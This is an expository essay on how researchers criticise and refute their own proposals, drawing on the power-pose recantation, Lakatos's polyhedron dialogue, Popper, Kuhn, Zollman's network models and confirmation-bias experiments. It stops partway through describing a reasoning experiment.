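# Self-Criticism and Self-Refutation in Research Communities

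## What does it mean to refute one's own proposal?

Self-criticism in research is a researcher's search for flaws in their own proposal, which may be a claim, a theory, a design or a method. It becomes self-refutation when the researcher shows that the proposal is false or fails. Logicians use "self-refuting" differently, to describe a statement that contradicts itself. Scientists generally regard self-criticism as part of the job, yet few announce that one of their own published findings is wrong.

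On 25 September 2016, Dana Carney, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a statement online saying that she no longer believed in "power poses" (Fortune, 2016). She wrote that "the evidence against the existence of power poses is undeniable" (text preserved in Decision Science News, *Power pose co-author*). Six years earlier, she, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap had published an experiment and reported that people who held expansive poses had more testosterone, less of the stress hormone cortisol, a stronger feeling of power and more appetite for risk than people who kept their limbs close to the body. Cuddy's TED talk on the idea drew tens of millions of views.

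Most of that evidence came from other people. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger sample and found no effect on hormones or risk-taking. Joseph Simmons and Uri Simonsohn then examined 33 papers that Carney and her co-authors had cited in a review. According to *The inconsistency of p-curve*, they collected the 24 statistically significant p-values (a p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no effect). When an effect is real, very small p-values should outnumber those just under the usual cut-off of .05, but these 24 did not show that pattern.

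Carney then added what she knew from having run the study. Her team had tested participants in batches of about 25, then 10, 7 and 5, and had checked the results along the way. Each extra check made a "significant" finding more likely to occur by chance. For risk-taking, one statistical test gave p = .052 and a less common one gave .05; the team reported the second. It had also asked many questions about feelings of power and kept the ones that "worked". Participants who took the gamble and won found out immediately. Winning itself raises testosterone, so the hormone result may have had nothing to do with posture.

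This was only partly a self-refutation, because outsiders carried out the failed replication. Carney added an insider's account of how such a finding could arise without a real effect.

### Who corrects, and when

A researcher can search hard for flaws in their own proposal and find none, and this still counts as self-criticism. Self-criticism is therefore hard to measure, because a search that finds no flaw usually leaves as little trace in the literature as no search at all.

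In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) distinguish individual from collective self-correction, which people conflate when they call science self-correcting. In individual self-correction, authors publicly point out errors in their own published work. In collective self-correction, a field removes its errors over time through reviewers, critics and replication teams, and it does not matter who finds them. This could happen even if no author ever recanted. Max Planck said that new truths win because their opponents eventually die. Rohrer and colleagues argue for individual self-correction largely because it takes less work. Authors know how they planned the study, how they processed the data and which analyses they ran. An outsider has to reconstruct all this from a scant methods section, ask the authors for the data, often without success, and perhaps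 repeat the experiment.

It also matters whether the author finds the flaw before or after publication. Before publication, the author loses some work and some pride, but nobody else has relied on the result. Afterwards, other people build on it. Carney particularly regretted her 2015 review because it had encouraged colleagues to do more work on a topic she had come to think was a waste of time. Readers see almost nothing of what authors throw away before publication, so nobody can infer from the scarcity of public recantations how much self-criticism goes on in private.

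Researchers also endorse this norm more than they follow it. Carney's example inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which called for public statements from researchers who had lost confidence in their own findings. Psychologists warmly praised the project, but very few submitted a statement.

### The cycle

A refutation does not have to end a proposal. Someone makes a proposal and someone attacks it. If the attack succeeds, the attacker states exactly what went wrong, and the proposer either abandons the proposal or revises it for another round of attack. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have made this an explicit routine called the builder-breaker method.

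The step people most easily skip is stating exactly how the proposal fails. A "break" is a specific demonstration of failure, such as a cipher that someone has read without the key, or a solid for which a theorem about solids gives the wrong number. General unease is not enough, because it gives the proposer nothing definite to repair.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) worked through the cycle in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, a dialogue about geometry. A teacher and pupils re-enact more than a century of dispute over one formula in a tidied-up order, and the footnotes give the real history.

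The formula is Leonhard Euler's. Count the vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and V − E + F = 2. For a cube that is 8 − 12 + 6. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy, in three steps:

1. Imagine the polyhedron as a hollow skin of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. The cube now gives 8 − 12 + 5 = 1, so it remains to show that every such flat network gives 1.
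2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which cancel out. (The cube's network becomes 8 − 17 + 10, still 1.)
3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Either one edge and one face go, or two edges, one vertex and one face, and in both cases the total stays the same. The last triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The first successful counterexample refutes a step of the proof but not the formula. A pupil removes a triangle from the middle of the cube's network, which takes away a face but no edge or vertex, so the third step is false as stated. The teacher amends it to cover only triangles on the boundary. The pupil then finds an order of removal in which the eighth triangle, though on the boundary, takes away two edges and no vertex and leaves the network in two pieces. The teacher could claim to have meant something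 narrower all along, but he declines out of intellectual honesty. He amends the step again to require that the triangles be removed in an order that keeps the total fixed. Another pupil asks how anyone knows that such an order exists.

Lakatos calls the cube a local counterexample here because it refutes one step of the argument but not the conclusion. A cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it is a global counterexample. It has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 rather than 2. The proof's first step also fails, because the surface cannot be laid flat after a face is removed from either the inner or the outer cube. Simon Lhuilier published this case in 1812–13, after seeing crystals enclosed in translucent ones in a friend's mineral collection. His editor, Joseph Gergonne, remarked that he had noticed it long before.

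More such solids turned up, or the pupils thought of them:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube standing on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

### What to do about the hollow cube

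One pupil wants to surrender, scrap the formula and start afresh. The rest look for something to save.

Delta keeps the conjecture's wording by narrowing the definition of a polyhedron. He says a polyhedron is a surface, and the hollow cube is two surfaces, one inside the other, so it was never a polyhedron and does not refute the conjecture. To exclude the joined tetrahedra, which form a single surface, he adds a requirement that exactly two faces meet at every edge. The picture frame meets that requirement, so he adds another about cross-sections. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Another pupil, Alpha, suggests that Delta save himself trouble by defining a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula. The geometer Ludwig Schläfli did nearly the same in 1852, when he rejected a star-shaped solid as "not a genuine polyhedron" because it did not satisfy Euler's equation.

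In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, Beta admits the exceptions and restricts the theorem, first to all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels and then, once the teacher has mentioned the joined tetrahedra, to those without "multiple structure" either. This is candid, but the list covers only the exceptions found so far. A small cube standing on a larger one has none of the three features, yet its V − E + F is 3 instead of 2. Beta also proposes restricting the theorem to convex solids, those with no dents or holes. That is much safer, but it excludes many dented solids that satisfy the formula and doesn't explain why convexity should matter.

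The teacher goes back to the proof and finds that the picture frame fails the first step, because it cannot be stretched flat after a face is removed. He writes that hidden assumption into the theorem, which now covers only "simple" polyhedra, those that can be stretched flat this way. This also excludes the hollow cube and the joined tetrahedra without listing them. Alpha then produces the small cube on the larger one, which is simple and still gives 3. It fails the second step, which assumes that a diagonal always cuts a face in two. The top of the larger cube is a ring around the base of the smaller one, and a single cut across a ring leaves it in one piece. The teacher adds a second condition, that a diagonal must cut every face in two.

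*A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) counts monster-barring (Delta's method), exception-barring (Beta's) and lemma-incorporation (the teacher's) as the three main strategies in the dialogue. They differ in what readers can learn from them. With the teacher's revised theorem, a reader can take a solid that nobody has yet discussed and work out whether the proof applies to it and, if not, where it fails. Beta's list of exceptions doesn't help with this, though Beta says openly that the claim is now narrower. Delta's definitions mostly protect the claim. A narrower concept of polyhedron may well be a better one, but the sentence "all polyhedra satisfy the formula" stays the same, so a reader cannot see that its author has conceded anything.

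People who use the teacher's method can still be tempted, as Delta was, to dismiss counterexamples. In the third part of the dialogue a pupil brings up the cylinder, which has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices. Without vertices it has no diagonals, so no diagonal fails to cut a face in two, and the cylinder literally meets both conditions of the improved theorem. Alpha, who has spent the lesson producing counterexamples and mocking Delta, has by now adopted that theorem, and he calls the cylinder a joke. "Now you are defending the theorem and abhor refutations!" the other pupil tells him. Alpha retreats to saying that the missing condition had been implicit all along.

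*Proofs and Refutations (II)* claims that most mathematicians are "particularly incapable" of improving a conjecture by refuting it when the conjecture is their own. Lakatos supports this with cases rather than a count. One is Louis Poinsot, who reported in 1809 that some star-shaped solids break Euler's formula, then wrote in 1858 that it holds for every polyhedron, including star-shaped ones, without mentioning that he had changed his mind. Lakatos infers from a passing sentence that Poinsot had started to count the faces as triangles. One of these solids gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 if it is counted as having 12 star-shaped faces, but 32 − 90 + 60 = 2 if it is counted as having 60 triangular ones. Lakatos thinks the reversal had to be cryptic because science offered no accepted form for announcing one, whereas Carney linked to hers from her CV.

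Experimental claims are rarely refuted as cleanly as formulas. Anyone can check the hollow cube by counting its edges, but after a failed replication, defenders of the original claim can still look for a condition that was present in the first study and absent from the second. Psychologists call such a condition a moderator, and searching for one can easily become a form of exception-barring. According to Decision Science News, Carney was sorry to have encouraged "moderator-type work".

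It can be right to restrict a claim rather than abandon it, and Carney may have given up too much. She doubted that the poses had any effect on "internal or psychological outcomes". *Investigating postures and movements associated with psychological arousal and valence* (Takayama and Sekiya, 2026) cites two meta-analytic reviews that found consistent effects on self-reported feelings of power but no reliable effects on hormones. Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, researchers who conducted one meta-analysis likewise confine the benefit to subjective experience and leave open whether the poses can change behaviour. So the hormone claim, which had made the original study striking, has fared badly, while a more modest claim about feelings survives. An author's verdict on their own work is good evidence about how the work was done, but it does not settle whether the effect exists.

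### Who does the attacking

A proposal's author knows it best and can look for flaws with the least effort, but must want to find them and be able to see them. Euler noticed a flaw in one of his own proofs, could not see how to fix it, and gave the proof up. Lhuilier later fixed it with what he called a "trifling observation".

Someone other than the author can be assigned to try to refute a proposal. Journal reviewers do this, and so do red teams, groups whose job is to find flaws in a plan, study or system. These critics have less stake in the proposal than its author, but how much they see and what happens to their findings may depend on whoever assigned them.

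A rival needs no encouragement to criticize a proposal, but often has little information about it. In 1869 J. C. Becker was the first to call a hidden assumption in Cauchy's proof an error. He thought he had a definitive solution of his own to offer, but he was working from another author's quotation of the proof.

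## Can a field correct itself if its members only defend their ideas?

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether scientists need to attack their own proposals when rivals are eager to do so. Some hold that scientists should try to refute their own theories. Others think a field does at least as well when scientists argue for their own side and leave the attack to competitors.

### Popper's demand

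Karl Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, traced his philosophy to Vienna in 1919, when he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case had presumably made that experience thousand-and-one-fold.

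Popper was bothered that no behaviour could count against Adler's theory, which attributed both drowning a child and dying to save one to feelings of inferiority. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, could be refuted. It implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars near the sun should look slightly shifted away from it. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and again at night, and finding no shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that anyone who looks for confirmations will find them for nearly every theory. He argued that confirmations should count only when they come from a serious attempt to refute the theory, and that researchers must agree beforehand which observations would refute it.

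A theory can be testable even if its author never tries to test it, so Popper also demanded that scientists try to refute their own theories. Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, quotes his 1959 version of this demand: "we ought to try as hard as we can to overthrow our solution".

Yet Popper did not think that science depended on scientists criticizing their own theories. The blog post *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) reproduces a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in which he says that scientists may put forward a theory fully convinced that it is unassailable, but their colleagues will take this as a challenge. In his view, objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation" of many scientists and from experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat.

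Popper even found a use for dogmatism. He wrote in 1970 that people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how powerful their theories are. Parusniková (2019), in *Popper's Flirt with Dogmatism*, thinks this concession undermines the rest of his philosophy. Popper described inquiry as a sequence that runs from a problem to a tentative theory, to the elimination of errors, and then to a new problem. Parusniková ironically inserts a stage of "dogmatic defence" after the theory, and objects that nobody can say how long it should last or who decides that it is over.

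Rowbottom suggests that Popper did not need to speak of dogma. A prediction depends on a theory and on other assumptions, such as that the instruments work. When the prediction fails, a scientist can reasonably check those assumptions before giving up the theory, which takes patience rather than dogma.

### The case for partisans

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, wanted scientists to be committed to their theories. In what he called normal science, researchers take the reigning theory for granted and use it to solve puzzles. If a researcher fails to solve one, colleagues blame the researcher and not the theory. Kuhn argued that scientists who stop to examine every anomaly get little done. If they instead push a theory as far as it will go, they eventually run into severe trouble, and then they know where criticism is worth the effort.

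Rowbottom replies that Kuhn never says how severe the trouble must be. He also doubts that puzzle-solving takes faith, since anyone can work out a theory's consequences without believing it. He thinks both men made the mistake of asking how one scientist ought to behave and then recommending that behavior to all scientists. A group can include some people who develop a theory and others who attack it.

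David Hull argued in *Science as a Process* (1988) that science already works roughly like this. He had watched rival schools of biologists feud over how to classify organisms. He thought that scientists rarely refute their own pet hypotheses after publishing them, but that this does little harm because their colleagues gladly do it for them. (Some psychologists likewise hold that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them.) Scientists also have a selfish motive to check one another's results, since building on a false one damages their own work.

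Philip Kitcher's 1990 paper on the division of cognitive labour also makes a case for ambition. In a simplified version of his model, ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. One method has a 60 per cent chance of success and another has 30 per cent, however many people use it. Each method that works earns a prize, which its users share equally. If all ten choose the better method, each can expect 6 per cent of a prize, while the first to switch can expect 30 per cent. Chemists therefore switch until seven use the better method, each expecting 8.6 per cent of a prize, and three use the other, each expecting 10 per cent. At that point nobody gains by switching. If all ten had selflessly chosen the method most likely to work, nobody would have tried the other.

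Michael Strevens's *The Knowledge Machine* (2020) attributes the discipline of science to a single "iron rule" that scientists must settle their disputes by empirical tests, and that only empirical evidence counts in their official publications. The rule lets them be as biased as they like in private. Strevens discusses Arthur Eddington, who led the eclipse observations that impressed Popper and who very much wanted Einstein to be right. One telescope showed a shift in the stars' positions close to half of what Einstein predicted, roughly the amount implied by the older physics if light consists of particles. Eddington and his colleagues set those plates aside and blamed the instrument. But they had to argue for this in print, where others could dispute it, and later astronomers could photograph other eclipses.

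Dang and Bright (2021) go further in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*. Their main case is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist of material particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. Most physicists thought the rays were pulses in the ether, and Bragg knew that experiments by his critic Charles Barkla supported that view. In 1910 he wrote privately that his theory was the best model anyone could devise at present and that he had "no right to claim more". Two years later physicists diffracted X-rays through crystals, which ended the theory. Bragg won a Nobel Prize in 1915 for work on crystals that grew out of this research, and Barkla won one in 1917.

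Dang and Bright think that Bragg behaved as a scientist should. He had used higher-energy X-rays, which act more like particles, and Barkla had used lower-energy ones, which act more like waves. Their theories could not both be true, and neither was, but both men had to publish before anyone could find out why their results differed. Dang and Bright add that many new claims about hard questions turn out to be false. Scientists who know this may well doubt their own conclusions, so a rule that authors must believe what they publish would favour the ignorant and the arrogant.

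Bragg is an awkward example for the partisans, though, because his letter shows that he had taken in the objections to the theory he defended in public. The preprint *The Mix Matters* distinguishes norms for belief from norms for inquiry. On that distinction, a scientist can lose confidence in an idea and still have good reason to keep working on it. Bragg seems to have done this, which is a form of self-criticism even if his readers saw little of it.

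Dang and Bright's permission is also narrower than their title suggests. Authors must have used proper methods and surveyed the literature that their field expects them to know, and that evidence alone must justify the conclusion. This standard is only as good as the field's methods. When Dana Carney's team tested power poses, many psychologists saw little wrong with checking the results during a study. The permission also covers only what scientists write for one another, and Dang and Bright hold advice to the public and policy-makers to a different standard.

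### How a community drops the better option

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman defended stubbornness more precisely, using a model that he introduced with the history of research on stomach ulcers. Since 1875 some researchers had suspected that bacteria cause ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a Gram stain, which shows the species responsible poorly. A silver stain would have revealed it, but people used silver mainly on nerve tissue. Palmer's study looked convincing, and most researchers dropped the idea for the next twenty years. In 1979 Robin Warren used a silver stain and saw the bacteria. He and Barry Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that these bacteria are the main cause of ulcers.

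Zollman thought that nobody in this story need have behaved badly. His model shows how a community of sensible people can make such a mistake:

1. Each scientist chooses between two methods. Each method has a fixed rate of success, which nobody knows.
2. A scientist's opinion of a method consists of two numbers, α and β, which work like successes and failures already seen. The estimated rate of success is α/(α + β).
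3. In every round the scientists use whichever method they currently think better. Nobody tries the other one just to learn about it.
4. They then add the new successes to α and the new failures to β, counting their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.
5. After 10,000 rounds, the community has succeeded if everyone has settled on the better method.

In a smaller version that is easy to work through by hand, four doctors can use an old treatment, which everyone knows cures half of all patients, or a new one, which in fact cures 60 per cent. They all start with α = 2 and β = 1 for the new treatment, an estimate of 0.67, so each tries it on ten patients. It cures 18 of the 40 instead of the expected 24. The last three columns of the table give each doctor's new estimate under three arrangements. In the ring, each doctor hears only from two neighbours, so doctors 1 and 3 never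 hear from each other, and neither do doctors 2 and 4.

| Doctor | Cures in ten patients | Everyone shares results | Ring | Everyone shares, stubborn doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

When everyone shares, each doctor's estimate becomes (2 + 18)/(3 + 40) = 0.47. This is below 0.5, so all four return to the old treatment. From then on nobody collects data on the new one, so the mistake is never corrected.

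In the ring, doctor 3 does not hear about doctor 1's bad luck. Doctor 3 has seen 15 cures in 30 patients, which gives 17/33 = 0.52, and carries on alone. If six in ten patients are cured in every later batch, doctor 2 comes back after one more round and the other two after three.

The stubborn doctors start with α = 40 and β = 20. Their first estimate is also 0.67, but it carries twenty times the weight. The same bad luck lowers it only to 58/100, so they continue even though they share all their results. But they also take longer to drop a worse treatment. If the new treatment cured only 40 per cent of each batch, the original doctors would drop it after 40 patients and the stubborn ones after 120.

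Zollman's simulations used success rates of 0.5 and 0.499 for the two methods, and each scientist made 1,000 attempts per round. Scientists connected in a ring found the better method more often than fully connected groups did. When he allowed much more extreme starting opinions, with α and β as high as 7,000, the fully connected groups did best instead. Scientists with such extreme opinions and few connections often failed to agree.

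Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the settings and found that sparse communication helps only in some of them. According to the blog post *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), they conclude that it helps only in hard problems, where the better option is difficult to recognize. In the example of the four doctors, if they all share their results, the chance that the first 40 patients put them off the new treatment is about 7 per cent. If the treatment cured 80 per cent of patients, it would be easier to recognize as better, and that chance would be about 1 in 200,000.

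A real community seldom knows which kind of problem it faces, so it cannot use the model to decide how much its members should talk to one another. Different models more consistently support the broader point that a community does well to pursue several options for a while before it settles on one.

Zollman's stubborn scientists also treat evidence much more fairly than people who only defend their ideas. They report every result accurately, give a colleague's failures the same weight as their own successes, and always change their minds given enough evidence. The model therefore supports conceding slowly, but not refusing to concede at all.

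### Four things the partisans need

The partisans' argument is that a field will correct its errors, even if authors only defend their claims, as long as four premises hold:

1. Motivated rivals exist.
2. These rivals can get the information they need.
3. Journals publish their criticism, and colleagues heed it.
4. The field can afford to correct its errors late.

Motivated rivals exist where two camps are fighting over one question, as Bragg and Barkla were. They are harder to find once a field agrees. After 1954 few researchers had any reason to look for bacteria in the stomach, because nearly all believed Palmer. The burden of attacking an accepted claim also falls on whoever does it, while everyone shares the benefit, so each scientist would rather somebody else did it. Hull's selfish motive for checking helps only with results that others want to use. An error in a paper that nobody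 builds on can go uncorrected indefinitely, though it probably does little harm.

A rival often needs little inside information to test a claim. Eva Ranehill's team could test the claims about power poses without Carney's private knowledge of the original study. This is the strength of Popper's appeal to experiments that anyone can repeat. But a failed replication does not show what went wrong in the original study, and for power poses, Carney herself had to explain that. Rivals are even worse off when a study is too expensive to repeat, because they depend on what the original researchers choose to disclose.

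Authors' inside knowledge also has limits. Palmer knew which stain he had used but had no reason to think it mattered, and it took someone who did things differently to find the flaw. He would probably have published the same paper even if he had been more self-critical.

Whether colleagues heed criticism depends on how their community is organized. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino named four conditions for effective criticism. There must be recognized places to publish it, and the community's beliefs must change over time in response to it. Critics and defenders must share standards. Intellectual authority must also be roughly equal, so that no view wins because its supporters are powerful.

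Bragg and Barkla argued in letters to *Nature*, both accepted experiments as the test, and the field changed its mind within a few years. The critics of the acid theory of ulcers had more difficulty. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Warren and Marshall published in 1984, but readers still trusted Palmer and at first did not believe them. Marshall was so frustrated that he drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The doubters had some reason for their view, since Lykoudis's reports were much less thorough than Palmer's study, but readers who follow the stronger-looking evidence will sometimes be wrong.

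Longino's demand that the community respond to criticism is hard to meet in a field of pure advocates. Even an excellent refutation in the best journal changes no beliefs if every reader is busy defending something. Partisans can answer that the criticized author need not concede, because undecided colleagues and newcomers will judge the dispute. This is plausible in a large field, but in a small one, where nearly everyone has a stake in the answer, there may be hardly anyone left to judge.

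Popper was careful to allow for late correction when he praised science as perhaps the only activity in which people systematically criticize errors and, "fairly often, in time", correct them (quoted on Today in Science History). Bragg's error lasted about five years and took other physicists some effort to deal with, and the dispute led to good experiments. The mistake about ulcers lasted about thirty years, during which doctors treated patients with acid-controlling drugs and the symptoms came back when patients stopped taking them. Some researchers in AI alignment argue that their field cannot wait for outside critics at all.

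The partisans' argument is therefore strongest for claims that only other scientists will act on, in fields with several competing groups and experiments that are cheap to repeat. When doctors or engineers will act on a claim before rivals have time to test it, the author's own search for flaws may be the only one that comes early enough.

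## Why is it hard to find the flaws in one's own idea?

An author can fail to deal with a flaw in three ways. The author may not look for it at all. The author may look without the knowledge or skill to find it, as Palmer did when he searched for stomach bacteria with a stain that shows them poorly. Or the author may find the flaw and explain it away. Psychologists often call all three "confirmation bias", a tendency to seek, notice and believe evidence for what one already thinks. The term is too broad to help an author much, because a remedy for one of these failures may not fix the others.

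### Guessing the rule behind 2, 4, 6

The best-known experiment is a guessing game. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so and they continued, for up to 45 minutes.

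The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Most students first guessed something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. These fit both the guess and the true rule, so the answer was always yes. Students could discover their mistake only by trying a set that fit the rule but not their guess, such as 1, 4, 9.

Six students got the rule right the first time, after trying eight sets on average. The 22 who began with a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. The successful students mostly tried sets that clashed with reasons they had already written down. They averaged 1.79 clashing sets for each agreeing one, compared with 0.24 for the others.

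Wason had also asked the students to use as few sets as possible, which gave them little reason to test widely. Ten of the 13 students who announced just one wrong rule got it right on their next try, so they could look beyond their first idea once somebody told them it was wrong.

Others only reworded their rule. One 19-year-old said the rule was to add two each time. When that was wrong, she said that the middle number is the mean of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, and then that the same number is always added. The last three are nearly the same rule. Wason compared this to magic, where people can always blame a failed spell on its pronunciation.

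### When it makes sense to test what you expect

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha thought that Wason's students were using a reasonable method in a game designed to defeat it. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987), they call the method positive testing, which means trying cases where you expect the answer yes. A positive test can still refute a guess. If Wason had answered no to 8, 10, 12, "goes up by two" would have been finished. Whether this can happen depends on how the guess overlaps with the truth, which the person guessing does not know. For the guess "goes up by two", there are five possibilities:

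| True rule | Guess compared with the truth | Can a set that fits the guess expose the error? | Can a set that breaks the guess expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | No | Yes (2, 4, 7) |
| Three even numbers | Partly overlaps | Yes (1, 3, 5) | Yes (4, 6, 2) |
| Consecutive even numbers, going up | Too broad | Yes (1, 3, 5) | No |
| Decreasing numbers | No overlap | Yes (any such set) | Yes (9, 5, 1) |
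| Goes up by two | Identical | No error to find | No error to find |

Wason's game is the case in the first row. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the students who never found their mistake would instead have been those who tried only sets that broke their guess.

Klayman and Ha also work out which kind of test is more likely to refute a guess. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 stars have planets, and an astronomer's theory picks out 100 stars, 60 of them correctly. If she observes a star predicted to have planets, which is a positive test, the chance that it has none is 40 in 100. If she observes a star predicted to have none, a negative test, the chance that it has planets is 40 in 900, or about 4 per cent. The positive test is therefore nine times as likely to prove her wrong. More generally, if a theory picks out a share p of all cases, and the same share really has the property,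 a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute the theory as a negative one. This makes it the better choice for anything that occurs in fewer than half of all cases, which Klayman and Ha think includes most things people want to explain.

The calculation assumes that the theory covers about the right number of cases. This assumption fails in Wason's game, because about a sixth of all sets of three numbers are in increasing order and far fewer go up by exactly two. A researcher whose theory is much too narrow has the same problem as the students. Such a researcher can start from known cases of the phenomenon and check whether the theory covers them. For example, meteorologists can visit places where tornadoes have struck and check whether the conditions they think produce tornadoes were present.

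It also helps to have a second hypothesis. Klayman and Ha describe a version of the game by Ryan Tweney and colleagues (1980), who told students that every set was either a "DAX" or a "MED". Increasing sets were DAX and all others were MED. Students did much better, though they tried even fewer sets that they expected to fail. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests on both. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* likewise accepts that most players of Wason's game fail to consider other hypotheses, but argues that they can succeed without trying to refute their own.

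Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Tweney had earlier run an experiment that more closely resembled research. In *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment* (1977), students watched particles move around shapes on a computer screen and formed a hypothesis about what stopped them. They then chose which screens to experiment on next. They mostly chose screens that would probably confirm their hypothesis over screens where they could test a different one, and instructions to look for disconfirming evidence did not change this. But students who did run into clear evidence against their hypothesis generally gave it up. They had failed to look for such evidence, but they had little reason to explain it away, because their reputations didn't depend on the hypothesis.

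People can also stop searching without noticing. Bilalic (2010) describes experiments in which chess players who had thought of one solution looked for a better one. They believed they were considering alternatives, but their attention kept returning to the parts of the board relevant to their first idea. An author who sincerely reports having looked hard for problems may have done the same.

### Scientists who have a side

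Scientists seem to do no better than other people at these games. Mahoney and DeMonbreun (1977), in *Psychology of the scientist*, compared 30 scientists holding PhDs with 15 conservative Protestant ministers and found no significant difference in reasoning skill, though later accounts often say the ministers did better. The ministers did take longer to start guessing and ran more experiments per hypothesis. A lack of skill in logic may be part of the problem. Mahoney also reported a survey in which more than half of the scientists did not recognize as valid the inference that refutation depends on: if the theory is true, this will happen; it did not happen; so the theory is false.

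In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short manuscript to 75 referees of a behaviourist psychology journal, and 67 returned reviews. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it afterwards. Behaviourists strongly denied that it does. One group of referees read results that favoured the behaviourist view. Another read the same paper with the labels on two of the curves swapped, so that the results went against it. On a scale from 0 to 6, the first group rated the method 4.2 on average, and the second rated the identical method 2.4.

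The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had not planned. It described eight children divided into groups of three, but its results covered twelve. Only 3 of the 12 referees who liked the results noticed the mistake (25 per cent), compared with 10 of the 14 who disliked them (71 per cent). The gap is striking, but the groups were small. The rest of the data fit this pattern less well. Among referees who read ambiguous results with a discussion that took one side, 54 per cent noticed the mistake when the discussion supported behaviourism and 29 per cent when it opposed it.

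*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a larger trial in medicine that found something similar. Emerson and colleagues sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the positive version's methods higher. This supports the idea that people check welcome results less carefully, although these reviewers were not defending a theory of their own.

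Mahoney's referees may have been partly right to be suspicious. If a scientist has strong grounds for a belief, a single experiment that contradicts it is more likely to be faulty than one that supports it. Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, accept this but do not think it explains everything. The referees also rated the presentation of the data higher when they liked the results, though a surprising result can be presented as clearly as any other. Mercier and Heintz also report that when Koehler (1993) studied how scientists judge research, the gap between their ratings of research that agreed with their beliefs and research that disagreed grew as the criteria became vaguer. One would expect this if scientists used the vagueness to justify rejecting what they disliked.

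All these people were judging someone else's paper. Cosmos' *Even scientists jump to conclusions and that's a problem* reports that another researcher found biases in scientists but conceded that his study did not show that these biases affect how scientists plan and evaluate their own projects.

Kevin Dunbar sat in on the meetings of working laboratories. Mercier and Heintz quote his finding that scientists who got results inconsistent with their hypotheses usually blamed an error "and hoped that the findings would go away". In a later analysis, he, Jonathan Fugelsang and others found that scientists blamed technical problems in nearly 90 per cent of such cases. Experiments do go wrong, and this explanation is often correct. Mercier and Heintz doubt that it is correct so often, partly because colleagues at the meetings rejected junior researchers' hasty excuses and made them come up with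 other hypotheses.

Dunbar found that senior scientists were less likely to dismiss inconvenient results and went straight to alternative hypotheses. Mercier and Heintz think these scientists had learned to anticipate what their colleagues would say. That is plausible, but scientists who were always good at this may also have been more likely to become senior.

### Judging your own argument as if it were someone else's

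These studies cannot show whether people are less critical of an argument because they made it, since people also differ in the arguments they make. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a trick to avoid this problem in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave 237 Americans, recruited online, five short logic problems and asked them to choose one of five answers to each and explain their choice. The participants then saw each problem again, with their previous answer and with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant. They could then change their answer.

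In one problem, the researchers presented each participant's real answer and explanation as another person's, and told the participant that they had given a different answer. The substitute was a common wrong answer if the participant had been right, and the right answer if the participant had been wrong.

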